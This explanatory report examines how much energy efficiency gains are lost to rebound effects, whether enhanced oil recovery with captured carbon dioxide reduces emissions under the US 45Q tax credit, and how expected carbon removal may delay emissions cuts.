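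Vehicle technology improved far more than fuel economy did. Knittel used data on nearly every model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006 to estimate how fuel economy varies with weight and engine power. Among passenger cars, 10 percent less weight was associated with a little over 4 percent more miles per gallon, and 10 percent less horsepower with 2.7 percent more. He counted the yearly improvement that such features did not explain as technical progress. If cars and light trucks had kept their 1980 weight and power, their fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent by 2006, but it rose by only 15 percent. MIT News puts the actual average at about 27 miles per gallon, compared with 37 if weight and power had not changed.

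A 60 percent rise in miles per gallon cuts the fuel needed for each mile by 37.5 percent, while a 15 percent rise cuts it by 13 percent. About two-thirds of the possible saving therefore went into heavier and more powerful vehicles. (An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Automobiles on Steroids* (2009), estimated a possible rise of nearly 50 percent, which would make the share about 60 percent.)

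The usual rebound measure leaves out the efficiency gain used for extra power, because it counts only extra driving and bases the expected saving on the fuel economy of the finished car. Suppose drivers respond to the 13 percent cut in fuel use per kilometre with an elasticity of 0.2. They drive 2.8 percent further, so fuel use per vehicle falls by 10.6 percent, and the usual measure gives a rebound of 19 percent. Compared with the 37.5 percent cut that the technology made possible, the loss is 72 percent.

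Not all of that loss is rebound, which includes only the weight and power that people bought because engines had become more efficient. Americans might have bought bigger cars anyway, because they got richer and petrol became 30 percent cheaper in real terms between 1980 and 2004. Knittel estimated what was technically possible, not what people would have bought if engines had not improved.

His results suggest that manufacturers will turn an efficiency gain into power when nothing forces them to use it to save fuel. Fuel-economy standards for passenger cars did not rise between 1990 and the time of his study. Unlike a research grant for better engines, a rising standard limits this kind of loss.

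Household appliances can have the same problem. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler studied a Mexican programme that paid people to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Households that replaced a refrigerator used only 7 percent less electricity, and those that replaced an air conditioner used more. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new refrigerators may have been much larger and the air conditioners quieter. The subsidy also left households with more money. By contrast, American households given efficient washing machines in a field trial studied by Davis washed only about 6 percent more clothes, mostly by putting more in each wash because the new machines were bigger.

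### Money spent on other things

With the new engine, the driver in the earlier example spends 880 dollars a year on petrol instead of 1,000, including the extra trips. If the driver spends the other 120 dollars on things that emit 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar, that adds 36 kilograms, or 9 percent of the 400 kilograms the engine should have saved. If the driver spends the 120 dollars on a flight that emits 1 kilogram per dollar, the loss is 30 percent.

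Researchers estimate this indirect rebound by combining data on what people buy with data on the energy needed to produce it. Some assume people spend extra money the same way they spend the rest of their income. Others compare richer and poorer households, or track how spending changes as incomes rise. According to Gillingham and colleagues, most recent estimates are between 5 and 15 percent. These studies assume the efficiency gain costs nothing.

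Adding direct and indirect effects from different studies can also exaggerate the total, because people can't spend the same money on both extra driving and a flight. Gillingham and colleagues put the combined effect at 20 to 40 percent in most cases. Chitnis and Sorrell, whose approach Stern considers sensible, estimated how British households adjust all their spending when an energy service gets cheaper, and the greenhouse gas emissions from producing what they buy. They found a combined rebound of 41 percent for gas, 48 percent for electricity and 78 percent for vehicle fuel. The loss can therefore be well above Gillingham and colleagues' range, even before wages and energy prices change.

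### Lower fuel prices for everybody else

How much of the saving other people's oil use cancels depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to a lower price. If d is the elasticity of demand for oil and s the elasticity of supply, the share lost is roughly

d / (d + s)

With d at 0.4 and s at 1, the loss is 29 percent. With d at 0.6 and s at 0.2, it is 75 percent, because producers keep pumping almost as much oil and the price falls until buyers take it.

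Gillingham and colleagues think 20 to 30 percent is most likely for oil, since they expect producers to adjust their output a lot in the long run. They calculated this range rather than measuring it. There are decent estimates of how drivers respond to prices but very little evidence on how oil supply does, and they had seen no estimates of the effect for electricity or gas. Lower prices may also discourage investment in new supply, as Turner has argued. Prices would then recover, which would reduce the rebound over time.

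### Faster growth

Growth is the hardest effect to measure. Efficiency can help energy-intensive industries expand faster than others. It can lead to inventions elsewhere, as when lighter materials for aircraft end up in cars. Spending the money it saves can also put idle workers and factories back to work, although few may be idle in a boom.

Gillingham and colleagues put the usual upper limit for total rebound at 60 percent, which is a subjective assessment. They add 30 percent for users' own responses, 25 for fuel prices and only 5 for growth. They suggest two estimates of the growth effect by Barker and co-authors, 11 and 21 percent, as alternatives to test. The 21 percent is for 2020, and the same study gives 41 percent for 2030. Replacing the 5 with 41 would bring the total to 96 percent, although this would count some of the users' extra spending twice.

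### Models of whole economies

Economists can model the whole economy instead of adding up separate effects. In a computable general-equilibrium model, equations describe how producers, households and foreign buyers respond to prices. Researchers run the model with and without an efficiency gain and compare energy use. Wages, fuel prices and the size of each industry can change between the two runs.

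*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 studies of this kind. The mean long-run rebound was 58 percent and the median was 55 percent. Thirteen of the studies found a rebound of about 50 percent or more.

The models make strong assumptions. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, lists perfectly competitive markets, consumers who make the best possible choices, and production in which doubling all inputs doubles output. Most models also assume that efficiency improvements cost nothing, and only one of the 21 studies included the cost of better equipment in its main estimate, so the results are a poor guide to expensive efficiency standards. The models also improve only the productivity of energy, which probably makes their rebound estimates too low, because a new machine often saves labour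 or materials too and so adds more to growth.

As in Saunders's growth model, estimates of the rebound depend heavily on how easily energy can replace labour and machines. Economists disagree about how easily it can, and Brockway and colleagues found only a tenuous link between the measured values and the ones modellers use. A study of Italy had a main estimate of 21 percent, but other plausible settings gave rebounds from 5 to 210 percent. For Spain, the main estimate was 87 percent and the range was 15 to 230 percent.

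The estimated rebound also depends on the area covered. Similar models gave about 30 percent for the United Kingdom and more than 130 percent for Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the gap to electricity exports. Scotland sells a lot of power to England and Wales, so its producers can expand much more when their costs fall. The Scottish figure is valid for energy use in Scotland, but it doesn't follow that total British energy use would rise.

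Brockway and colleagues also reviewed 12 studies that used other methods, with a mean of 71 percent.

| Method | Studies | Mean rebound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-equilibrium models | 21 | 58% | Uncertain assumptions about substitution |
| Other economic models | 4 | 62% | Structure can determine the result |
| Statistical estimates | 4 | 104% | Hard to isolate the effect of efficiency |
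| Growth accounting | 4 | 46% | Misses much of the rebound |

The mean for statistical estimates is fragile. One of the four studies, by Adetutu and co-authors, found a rebound of 90 percent in the short run and minus 36 percent in the long run. The published mean of 104 percent is correct only if it uses the short-run figure. With the long-run figure, it would be 73 percent, and the mean of all 12 studies would fall from 71 to about 60 percent. Stern doubts the long-run figure because the method multiplies the short-run energy saving by about 13. Another of the four studies estimated a rebound of minus 2,716 percent for Brazil, which is too extreme to take literally.

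Growth accounting has the opposite problem. It treats the fall in energy use per unit of GDP as the efficiency gain. But if factories respond to better machines by using more energy and less labour, energy use per unit of GDP falls by less than the machines improved. Stern points out that most of the rebound has then already been subtracted from the measured gain.

Two studies based on US data show how much a rebound estimate depends on the model's structure. Lemoine's model gives a rebound of 38 percent for an improvement across the whole economy, while Rausch and Schwerin's gives 102 percent for 1960–2011. In Rausch and Schwerin's model, efficiency improves partly because energy-using machines get cheaper, and cheaper machines always raise energy use, whatever numbers go into the model. Stern still calls theirs probably the most credible study of this type, because it is fitted to 50 years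 of data.

### Tracing sudden falls in energy use

Stern and his co-authors have tried to estimate rebound directly from historical data, with as few assumptions about the economy as possible. In *Macroeconomic Time-Series Evidence That Energy Efficiency Improvements Do Not Save Energy*, Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019) used US figures on energy use, GDP and energy prices. They predicted each period's figures from earlier ones, then examined the prediction errors. One cause can affect several errors, as when an unexpected boom raises both GDP and energy use. They therefore used independent component analysis to separate the errors into causes, or shocks, that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

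The technique doesn't show what each shock is, so the researchers take the one that explains a fall in energy use when neither GDP nor prices do, and interpret it as an improvement in efficiency. They count the immediate fall as the potential saving and whatever remains of it later as the actual saving. If energy use falls by 2 percent at first and is still 0.1 percent lower after four years, the rebound is 95 percent. Bruns and colleagues found a rebound of about 100 percent after four years.

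In *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022) added 41 to 56 further data series for each country, such as unemployment, exchange rates and share prices, to account for other things that might have influenced both energy use and the economy. They condensed these series into two factors. After two years, rebound was between 78 and 101 percent in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. The margin of error included 100 percent in every country, so the study cannot distinguish a small lasting saving from a small increase in energy use.

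The weak point is that the shock may not be an efficiency improvement. A mild winter or a long strike at a steelworks also lowers energy use for a while, and use then returns to normal. Unless the other data account for such events, the recovery looks like rebound. Stern himself says it is easy to question whether this work has identified an efficiency improvement. It is also surprising that nearly the whole saving disappears within two to four years, because studies of drivers and households find mostly small responses in the short run, and new factories take years to build.

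Recent work has not changed the range. Santetti applied a similar method to US data from 1976 to 2024 but allowed the relationships to change over time. Estimated rebound was close to 100 percent in most periods and above it mainly in the early 1990s. However, Santetti first removed the long-run trend from energy use. A lasting efficiency gain would lower that trend, and the remaining variation tends to return to normal after any disturbance. The method is therefore likely to find that savings fade even if they last. Magazzino (2026), in *Energy Efficiency Gains and the Rebound Effect*, studied household electricity use in 25 European countries and still described the evidence on economy-wide rebound for European households as limited.

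Before any of these studies appeared, Gillingham and colleagues doubted that such estimates were possible. The ideal test would need two identical worlds, only one of which gets the invention. In the real world, efficiency, incomes and product quality all improved together over the last century, and energy use rose. They were also sceptical of simulations, because modellers often base the key relationships on correlations. The newer time-series work partly addresses this objection by letting GDP and prices change in response to the shock, but it still lacks an event that everyone would recognise as purely an efficiency gain.

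### Three centuries of lighting

Tsao and co-authors, whose work Stern cites, found that people spent a constant share of GDP on light for three centuries, while lamps became far more efficient. With a constant share, the energy used for lighting at a given energy price depends only on GDP, not on lamp efficiency. People therefore took the whole efficiency gain as extra light, a rebound of 100 percent.

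This reading assumes that demand for light grows in exact proportion to income and that light became cheaper only because lamps improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incomes rose tenfold, the price of light fell to a hundredth, and each 1 percent of extra income raised demand for light by 1.3 percent. Higher incomes would then explain more of the extra light, and a constant share of spending would imply a rebound of about 85 percent.

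The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Van Benthem found that economic growth in developing countries takes as much energy as it once did in today's rich countries, although many of the products people buy are now far more efficient. People must have shifted towards goods and services that need more energy. If efficiency caused the whole shift, rebound would be about 100 percent. In Hart's model, higher incomes cause part of the shift, and rebound is 50 percent.

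For most of those three centuries, light was expensive and people made do with very little. As with heating, demand weakens once a household has enough, so an efficient lamp can save most of the expected electricity in a well-lit home but almost none in a home that has had little light. Suppose an LED lamp needs a sixth of the electricity of an old bulb. If the elasticity of demand for light is 1, the household uses six times as much light and saves nothing. At 0.5, it uses about two and a half times as much light, and the rebound is 29 percent. At 0.2, the rebound is 9 percent.

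New uses can delay the point at which people have enough. Brockway and Sorrell (2021), in *Why 'rebound effects' may cut energy savings in half*, note that cheaper lighting leads people to light larger areas, more brightly and for longer. Demand in a living room may level off while shops and streets get brighter. The lighting record also leaves out whatever people did with any money they saved on lighting.

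### Partial loss and backfire

Studies of every kind find that extra use usually cancels some of the saving, and the whole-economy studies mostly suggest that it cancels about half or more. There is much less evidence that backfire is general. Of the 33 studies that Brockway and colleagues reviewed, six found a rebound of 100 percent or more, and the time-series estimates cluster around 100 percent, not clearly above it. These estimates are compatible with efficiency saving very little energy in the long run, which would be bad for climate policy even without backfire.

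Backfire is more plausible in some industries than in others. In a Norwegian model, it occurred when metal producers used electricity more efficiently, but rebound was only modest in fishing and road transport. In Lemoine's model, an improvement in the energy industry itself has a rebound of 80 percent, because it makes energy cheaper for everybody. Existing rules also affect rebound. If a standard already determines how efficient cars are, an invention that makes efficiency cheaper may lower the price of the car without saving any fuel per kilometre. Fullerton and Ta found backfire in a theoretical model of this situation. In the same model, tightening an expensive standard saved more energy than the standard required.

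Efficiency gains can raise carbon emissions even when they reduce energy use. One of the 21 general-equilibrium studies looked at a Scandinavian economy with low-carbon electricity and found that making homes more efficient led to an energy rebound of about 40 percent but a carbon rebound of more than 100 percent. Households saved mostly clean electricity, while the extra activity elsewhere in the economy used dirtier energy.

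Brockway and colleagues found that most of the models behind well-known climate scenarios leave out many causes of rebound. In 9 of 15 scenarios, energy use per unit of GDP falls by more than 2.4 percent a year in the 2020s, twice the average rate since 1971. If efficiency saves less energy than these scenarios assume, meeting the same climate targets will take more low-carbon energy, carbon capture and carbon removal.

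## Whether oil produced with captured carbon dioxide lowers emissions

In the United States, more than 90 percent of captured carbon dioxide went to oil recovery in 2025, according to Earth Track, which opposes the subsidies for it. Injecting carbon dioxide into an oil field stores carbon but also produces more fuel. The effect on emissions depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide stays underground for each barrel produced, and on whether the oil replaces other oil or adds to the total that people burn.

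### In the reservoir

Oil first flows out of a field under natural pressure. When the pressure drops, operators usually inject water to push out more. Capillary forces hold much of the remaining oil in tiny pores. Carbon dioxide can free some of it because, at high enough pressure, the gas mixes with the oil, making it swell, get thinner and flow towards the wells. American experience suggests that this can recover an extra 5 to 15 percent of a field's original oil, according to the IEA's *Storing CO2 through Enhanced Oil Recovery* (2015).

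Carbon dioxide flows much more easily than oil, so it tends to move straight to the production wells and bypass most of the oil. Over 90 percent of projects have therefore alternated the gas with water, which slows the gas and spreads it more evenly. Operators also need to buy less gas for each barrel, which saves them money but stores less carbon.

Some of the injected carbon dioxide comes back up with the oil. Because the operator paid for this gas, it separates it, compresses it and injects it again. Each time, some of the gas stays underground, trapped in pores or dissolved in the remaining oil and water, and the operator buys new gas to replace it. In 2012, operators at the Weyburn-Midale project in Canada injected 13,000 tonnes a day, half of it new and half recycled, and produced about 18,000 extra barrels of oil a day. They therefore injected 0.72 tonnes per extra barrel, of which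 0.36 tonnes was new. Only the new gas can count towards storage, because the recycled gas had already been injected at least once.

*Potential of CO2-EOR for Near-Term Decarbonization* reports that 90 to 95 percent of purchased carbon dioxide stays underground. It may not stay there permanently, because much of the gas can still move at the end of a project, and operators of larger projects usually pump it out and use it in another part of the field. The IEA says that to count as storage, a project also needs checks for leaky old wells, monitoring, and well plugs that resist corrosion.

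### Where the gas comes from

Most of the carbon dioxide used in American oil recovery still comes from natural underground deposits, and moving it to an oil field avoids no emissions. The climate case for CO2-EOR therefore applies only to captured CO2, which would normally have gone into the air.

### One barrel

US operators inject 300 to 600 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel of oil produced, according to the IEA's *Can CO2-EOR really provide carbon-negative oil?* (2019). Burning the oil releases about 400 kilograms, and producing, processing and transporting it releases about 100 more. If all the injected gas stays underground, the net effect ranges from 200 kilograms emitted to 100 kilograms stored per barrel, and producers can call the oil "carbon-negative" if they inject more than 500 kilograms per barrel.

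That label should be used with care, because only one party can claim the stored gas. If a coal plant sells its electricity as low-carbon because it captured the gas, the oil company can't also subtract that gas from its oil's emissions. Even when 600 kilograms are stored per barrel, the gas came from coal that had been underground, so burning the coal and the oil still adds 500 kilograms to the air. The IEA points out that the oil can reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide only if the gas comes from the air or from plant material.

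The per-barrel calculation also leaves out the oil market. Finding out whether a project lowers total emissions requires comparing the world with the project to the world without it.

### One tonne

In the IEA's 2015 analysis, one tonne of captured carbon dioxide yields about 3.3 barrels of oil under conventional practice. The same amount of conventional oil would emit 1.70 tonnes of carbon dioxide from well to exhaust pipe. The analysis uses a displacement rate of 84 percent, meaning that this share of the new oil replaces other oil and the rest adds to consumption.

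| Step | Tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Gas stored in the field | −0.99 |
| Emissions from running the field | +0.23 |
| Transporting, refining and burning 3.3 barrels | +1.56 |
| Balance if all the oil is extra | +0.80 |
| Other oil that stays in the ground (84% of 1.70) | −1.43 |
| Net change | −0.63 |

*Net CO₂ Emission Reductions from Anthropogenic CO₂-EOR*, from the Clean Air Task Force, which campaigns for carbon capture, expresses this result as a cut of 0.19 tonnes per barrel, or 37 percent of a conventional barrel's emissions. But this figure credits all the stored gas to the oil, so the power plant can't claim any of it.

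Without displacement, the project adds 0.80 tonnes. The whole benefit therefore comes from oil that somebody else doesn't produce. If D is the displacement rate, the net change is

0.80 − 1.70 × D

| Displacement rate | Net change per tonne of gas |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.90 |
| 84% | −0.63 |
| 70% | −0.39 |
| 60% | −0.22 |
| 50% | −0.05 |
| 47% | 0 |
| 40% | +0.12 |
| 0% | +0.80 |

The benefit disappears if the displacement rate falls to about 47 percent. This threshold depends on the kind of oil displaced. If it is the cleanest type in the IEA's data, the threshold is about 53 percent, and 84 percent displacement cuts emissions by 0.47 tonnes. If it is the dirtiest, the threshold is about 29 percent, and the cut at 84 percent displacement is 1.50 tonnes.

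### How much other oil stays in the ground

As with the oil saved by efficient cars, the outcome depends on how producers and buyers respond to a lower price. With s as the elasticity of supply and d as the elasticity of demand, the displacement rate is

s / (s + d)

The IEA estimated displacement with a model of world oil supply up to 2050, in which oil demand follows a scenario with about 6 degrees of warming. The model's demand elasticity rises from 0.1 in the short run to 0.2 in the long run. The report's text puts displacement at about 80 percent, but reproducing the 0.63 tonnes requires CATF's figure of 84 percent.

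Almutairi and Pierru, in *Mitigating Climate Change While Producing More Oil*, object that a displacement rate of 80 percent requires supply to be four times as responsive as demand. They use published elasticities of 0.056 for supply and 0.055 for demand, which give a rate of about 50 percent. They also count the energy used for capture. A gas plant with capture turns 45.7 percent of its fuel energy into electricity, compared with 51.5 percent without, so it burns more fuel for the same output, and a tenth of its carbon dioxide still escapes. Each captured tonne therefore cuts the plant's emissions by only 0.87 tonnes. With these changes, and displaced oil that is somewhat dirtier, the net cut under conventional practice is 0.05 tonnes instead of 0.63.

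Almutairi and Pierru work at KAPSARC, a research centre in Saudi Arabia, and conclude that governments should recognise the technology as part of the solution, so hostility to oil is unlikely to explain their low estimate. But they use short-run elasticities, while an oil field runs for decades. Gillingham and colleagues' long-run range for the oil-price effect implies a displacement rate of 70 to 80 percent, which would cut emissions by about 0.4 to 0.55 tonnes before accounting for the energy used in capture. That range is uncertain, so the cut could plausibly be small or substantial.

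### More gas for each barrel

Displacement matters less if operators store more carbon dioxide per barrel. The IEA compared conventional practice, which stores 0.3 tonnes a barrel, with two alternatives that store 0.6 and 0.9 tonnes. Even if the oil displaces no other oil, the alternatives cut emissions by 0.06 and 0.34 tonnes respectively per tonne of carbon dioxide. The cuts rise to 0.73 and 0.79 tonnes with the IEA's displacement figure, and to 0.46 and 0.60 tonnes with Almutairi and Pierru's assumptions.

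No oil field was run both to produce oil and to store carbon dioxide when the IEA published these figures. An operator who pays for carbon dioxide wants to use as little as possible. A payment for storage weakens this incentive, but Singh, Singh and colleagues argue in *Putting the genie back in the bottle* that it reverses the incentive only if it exceeds the cost of capturing and storing the gas. They cite an estimate for carbon dioxide captured from the air, which assumes a tax credit of 130 dollars a tonne and an oil price of 60 dollars a barrel. It finds that beyond roughly 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, selling the extra oil would no longer cover the cost of producing it.

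### When the count starts and stops

*Potential of CO2-EOR for Near-Term Decarbonization* contrasts two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. One counted all emissions from the coal mine to the burning of the fuel and found that oil recovery had emitted more than it stored. The other counted only emissions at the oil field and found a net reduction.

The result also depends on the years a study covers. *Environmental and Operational Performance of CO2-EOR as a CCUS Technology* (Núñez-López, Gil-Egui and Hosseini, 2019) simulates 25 years of carbon dioxide injection at Cranfield, an oil field in Mississippi. It counts emissions from the point where the gas enters the field to the burning of the fuel, and compares four ways of injecting the gas. At first the operator injects a lot of new gas and little oil comes out. Later, the operator injects recycled gas instead of buying more,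 so storage stops growing while oil production continues.

Total storage stayed ahead of total emissions for 13 to 16 years with continuous gas injection and for 13 to 18 years with alternating gas and water. By year 25, all four methods had emitted more than they stored. These are running totals, so yearly emissions must have overtaken yearly storage well before total emissions overtook total storage. The oil produced in between was therefore adding to emissions while the project as a whole still counted as carbon-negative.

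Operators could keep net emissions negative for longer by injecting surplus recycled carbon dioxide into a saline formation under the oil field. If they also alternated carbon dioxide and water injection in the oil field, net emissions might stay negative for the whole project. The methods that surrounded the field with a curtain of injected water needed the least new carbon dioxide per barrel and were the worst for the climate.

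The study, which the US Department of Energy funded, leaves out the energy used to capture the carbon dioxide. It also assumes that the gas is captured, although Cranfield's comes from natural deposits. But it doesn't subtract emissions from the oil that Cranfield's oil displaces, so the later years may be less harmful than they look.

Gasós, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon footprint of oil produced through enhanced oil recovery using carbon dioxide*, also count the oil that a field produced before gas injection began. The carbon dioxide from burning a cubic metre of oil takes up about 3.4 cubic metres in the reservoir, and offsetting the emissions from capture and injection raises the space needed to about 4 cubic metres. Removing the oil frees only 1 cubic metre. They therefore argue that a field can store all the carbon dioxide from its oil only if oil makes up no more than about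 a quarter of the fluid that comes out, with water making up most of the rest.

A conventional field starts with much more oil than that. But after decades of water injection, most of what comes out is water, so the last phase can meet the condition. Gasós and colleagues checked this with data from 16 projects, assuming that the injected carbon dioxide came from the air. In the years of gas injection alone, 11 projects emitted more than they stored and five did not. When they added the earlier oil, which they assumed to be 35 percent of what the field originally held, every project emitted more than it stored, and half emitted between 3.7 and 6.6 times as much.

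Whether to count the earlier emissions depends on the decision. If a field is already depleted, injecting carbon dioxide can't undo those emissions, so they should not count against a new project there. Gasós and colleagues accept that there may be a case for leaving them out. If a company has yet to develop the field, the early oil is part of the decision, and calling only the last phase carbon-neutral would be misleading. Gasós and colleagues see one possible exception in residual oil zones, deep formations that hold mostly salt water and a little oil and that companies haven't yet exploited.

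### Carbon dioxide from the air

Occidental Petroleum's subsidiary 1PointFive plans to capture carbon dioxide from the air, inject it into oil fields and sell "net-zero oil". Because the carbon dioxide doesn't come from a power plant, no plant can also claim credit for capturing it. But capturing a tonne from the air takes about 2.5 to 2.8 megawatt-hours of heat and 0.4 to 0.5 megawatt-hours of electricity.

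Singh and colleagues calculated the emissions of oil produced with captured carbon dioxide many times, each time drawing uncertain inputs, such as the source of electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide stored per barrel, from a realistic range. They assumed that natural gas supplies the heat and that the plant captures 90 percent of the resulting carbon dioxide. The average was 449 tonnes per thousand barrels, 18 percent below the roughly 550 tonnes for conventional oil. Ninety-five percent of the results fell between 345 and 553 tonnes, and the lowest was 249.

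These figures leave out displacement, the amount of other oil that each barrel replaces. A barrel that emits 449 kilograms lowers total emissions only if it replaces more than 82 percent of a barrel that emits 550. Even at the favourable rate of 84 percent, the cut is about 13 kilograms a barrel. Oil produced with carbon dioxide captured from the air therefore does little for the climate unless the capture plant runs on cleaner energy.

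With carbon-free heat and electricity, the oil could reach net zero at sites that store at least 500 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel, the same threshold as in the simple per-barrel calculation. Singh and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of sites in the continental United States could do this.

### The American tax credit

In July 2025 the US tax credit for captured carbon dioxide used in oil recovery (section 45Q of the tax code) rose from 60 to 85 dollars a tonne, the same as for saline storage. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, it rose from 130 to 180 dollars. S&P Global reports that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, had campaigned for the increase. The higher rate applies only to equipment that started operating after 4 July 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Enhanced Oil Recovery and Carbon Capture* (2025).

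Enverus' *Making enhanced oil recovery great again* (2025) forecasts that the change will cut production costs by 40 percent, so that some projects break even at an oil price of 16 dollars a barrel. Enverus sells data and analysis to energy companies. At 3.3 barrels per tonne of carbon dioxide, the extra 25 dollars is worth about 7.50 dollars a barrel if the capture plant passes all of it on to the oil company.

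Forecasts of the effect on oil output differ. The Payne Institute's *Keeping Up with Carbon* predicts more oil recovery, while Argus Media, an energy news service, suggests that interest may shift only slightly. Mardhani's *CO2 Gets a Raise*, also from Enverus, says the old credit of 60 dollars already made oil recovery commercially viable. If so, part of the increase in the credit will go to projects that companies would have built anyway.

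### What the credit replaces

The IEA's cut of 0.63 tonnes assumes that the carbon dioxide would otherwise have gone into the air. The IEA says in a footnote that it is comparing the project with saline storage, but its calculation credits the project with the full stored tonne, which makes sense only if the carbon dioxide would otherwise have been emitted. The tax credit could also change what happens to carbon dioxide that companies would have captured anyway, or which source of it an existing oil field uses.

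| Without the credit for oil recovery | Change in emissions per tonne |
|---|---|
| The plant emits the gas and the field does not produce the extra oil | −0.63 |
| The plant emits the gas and the field produces the same oil with natural carbon dioxide | About −1 |
| A company stores the gas in a saline formation and the field does not produce the extra oil | About +0.37 |

These figures assume 84 percent displacement and leave out the energy used for capture and saline injection. Supporters often have the middle case in mind. According to S&P Global, they argue that the credit encourages oil companies to switch from mined to captured gas. Jeff Brown of the EFI Foundation, a think tank, told a panel that he would "rather not do any of it" but preferred oil recovery to releasing the gas. Both arguments are sound if the gas would otherwise have reached the air.

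The last case could well happen. The American Oil & Gas Reporter's *45Q Tax Credit Parity Significantly Improves CO2 EOR Economics* quotes Enverus as saying that pipelines can now connect nearby plants to existing oil-recovery projects instead of storage wells, which take a long time to permit. Where that happens, the credit raises emissions even on the IEA's favourable assumptions. However, saline storage only counts as the alternative if the company could have got a permit for it.

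Earth Track says that the US Energy Information Administration expects oil recovery's share of captured gas to fall in later decades. But the agency's analysts told Earth Track that this partly reflects limits in how they model new oil projects. (The brief's figure of more than 90 percent through 2050 is the share of captured gas that comes from fossil-fuel plants, not the share that goes to oil fields.)

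California has banned oil recovery with captured carbon dioxide. Critics of the practice cite reviews of life-cycle studies. One 2025 review, quoted by Earth Track, found that oil produced with carbon dioxide from industrial sources had emissions 4 to 11 percent above the world average for crude. This compares emissions per barrel, so on its own it doesn't show how much total emissions change.

### The cost and the checks

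The US Treasury expects the 45Q credit to cost 67.9 billion dollars in 2026–2035, up from 43.4 billion in its previous ten-year estimate. These figures cover all uses of captured gas, not only oil recovery. Earth Track attributes most of the increase to the higher rate for oil fields.

The government pays 85 dollars for each tonne stored, regardless of how much emissions fall. If each stored tonne cuts emissions by 0.63 tonnes, as the IEA estimates, the government pays 135 dollars per tonne of emissions cut. With Almutairi and Pierru's estimate of 0.05 tonnes, it pays 1,700 dollars. If 85 dollars is the right credit for saline storage, the IEA's figure would justify about 54 dollars for oil recovery. Almutairi and Pierru thought even the old credit of 60 dollars was slightly too generous.

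All these sums depend on the gas staying underground, and in 2026 the government changed how companies can prove that it does. On 14 August the Treasury and the tax authority, the IRS, issued Notice 2026-50 in response to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) plans to change its reporting rules, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *IRS Extends 45Q Carbon Capture Tax Credit, ARCH2 Lifeline* (2026). The notice lets oil-recovery projects claim the credit if an independent engineer or geologist certifies that they meet the EPA's requirements as of the end of 2025. The law firm McGuireWoods explains that this certification replaces a filing with the EPA.

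Companies had reason to want a clear route to the credit. Cohn (2026), in *Carbon capture tax credit claims face long delays and rejections*, describes heavy compliance requirements and long waits for claimants. But in October 2026, IEEFA's *Planned Treasury rule change could hide billions in CO2 tax credit claims* warned that a further proposed rule would make companies' claims harder to verify. IEEFA, a research institute critical of carbon capture, also has an interest in this dispute, but a credit that pays by the tonne does depend on someone being able to check the amount claimed.

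## Whether the promise of carbon capture delays emissions cuts

The expectation of carbon capture can affect emissions long before anyone builds a capture plant. According to Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020), authorities for years approved new coal plants on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready". If the authorities would otherwise have refused permission and nobody ever adds the equipment, the promise of capture will have caused decades of emissions.

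Researchers use the term "mitigation deterrence" for cases where governments, companies or individuals reduce or delay emissions cuts because they expect carbon capture or removal to compensate later. Most of the research is about carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it durably, for example by growing forests or filtering the air with machines. The AMDEG project's *Mitigation deterrence effects of GGRs* (2020), a briefing from Lancaster University, compares mitigation deterrence to having an extra doughnut after a healthy run. The more worrying case is eating the doughnut first and never going for the run, which corresponds to delaying emissions cuts in expectation of carbon removal that never happens.

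Rebound happens only after people start using a more efficient technology. A driver with a better engine may take extra trips, but these usually cancel only part of the fuel saving. Deterrence can happen when people merely expect carbon capture to work in the future, so there may be no saving at all. If they turn out to be wrong, the emissions will already have happened.

### How a promise can raise emissions

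Duncan McLaren, a member of the Lancaster project, published an estimate of the possible damage in 2020. He distinguishes three routes.

Planned carbon removal may not happen. Suppose a government plans to remove 100 tonnes and therefore cuts emissions by 70 tonnes less than it otherwise would. If the removal fails, emissions are 70 tonnes higher than if nobody had promised it. If the government had still made its full cuts, the failed removal would not have added to emissions.

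Carbon removal can also have side effects that raise emissions. Growing energy crops may release carbon from the soil, and companies may sell captured carbon dioxide to oil fields, which use it to extract more oil. Like rebound, these effects occur only once the technology is in use.

Finally, people may forgo cuts without any plan to replace them. In McLaren's example, volunteers plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees may each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. Together they could emit 400 tonnes. The forgone cuts can therefore exceed all the promised removal.

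### From promises to tonnes and degrees

McLaren estimates how much carbon dioxide each route could add by 2100 in a world that aims to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. The figures below are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, converted from his figures in tonnes of carbon.

| Route | Little removal planned | Much removal planned |
|---|---|---|
| Planned removal fails | 180 | 840 |
| Side effects | 90 | 490 |
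| Cuts forgone in anticipation | 1,090 | 670 |
| Total | 1,360 | 2,000 |

For failed removal, he takes the amounts in published climate scenarios and assumes that 70 percent replaces emissions cuts and that none of the removal happens. He bases the 70 percent on comparisons between scenarios with more and less removal. He accepts that complete failure may seem unlikely, but points out that fusion power is still decades away, as it was decades ago.

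The side effects come from oil recovery and changes in land use. For the high figure for oil recovery, McLaren assumes that none of the oil replaces other oil. If 84 percent of it did, as the IEA assumed, oil recovery would reduce emissions rather than add to them.

McLaren's estimate of forgone cuts is the crudest. Supporters often suggest that removal will cost less than 100 dollars a tonne, so he treats every cut that costs more than that as vulnerable. These cuts come to about 1,990 billion tonnes, half of all the reductions in his baseline. From this he subtracts the planned removal and the emissions that the 1.5-degree target still allows, and he assumes that people forgo the rest. One odd result is that a smaller promise of removal puts more cuts at risk, because he subtracts less from the total.

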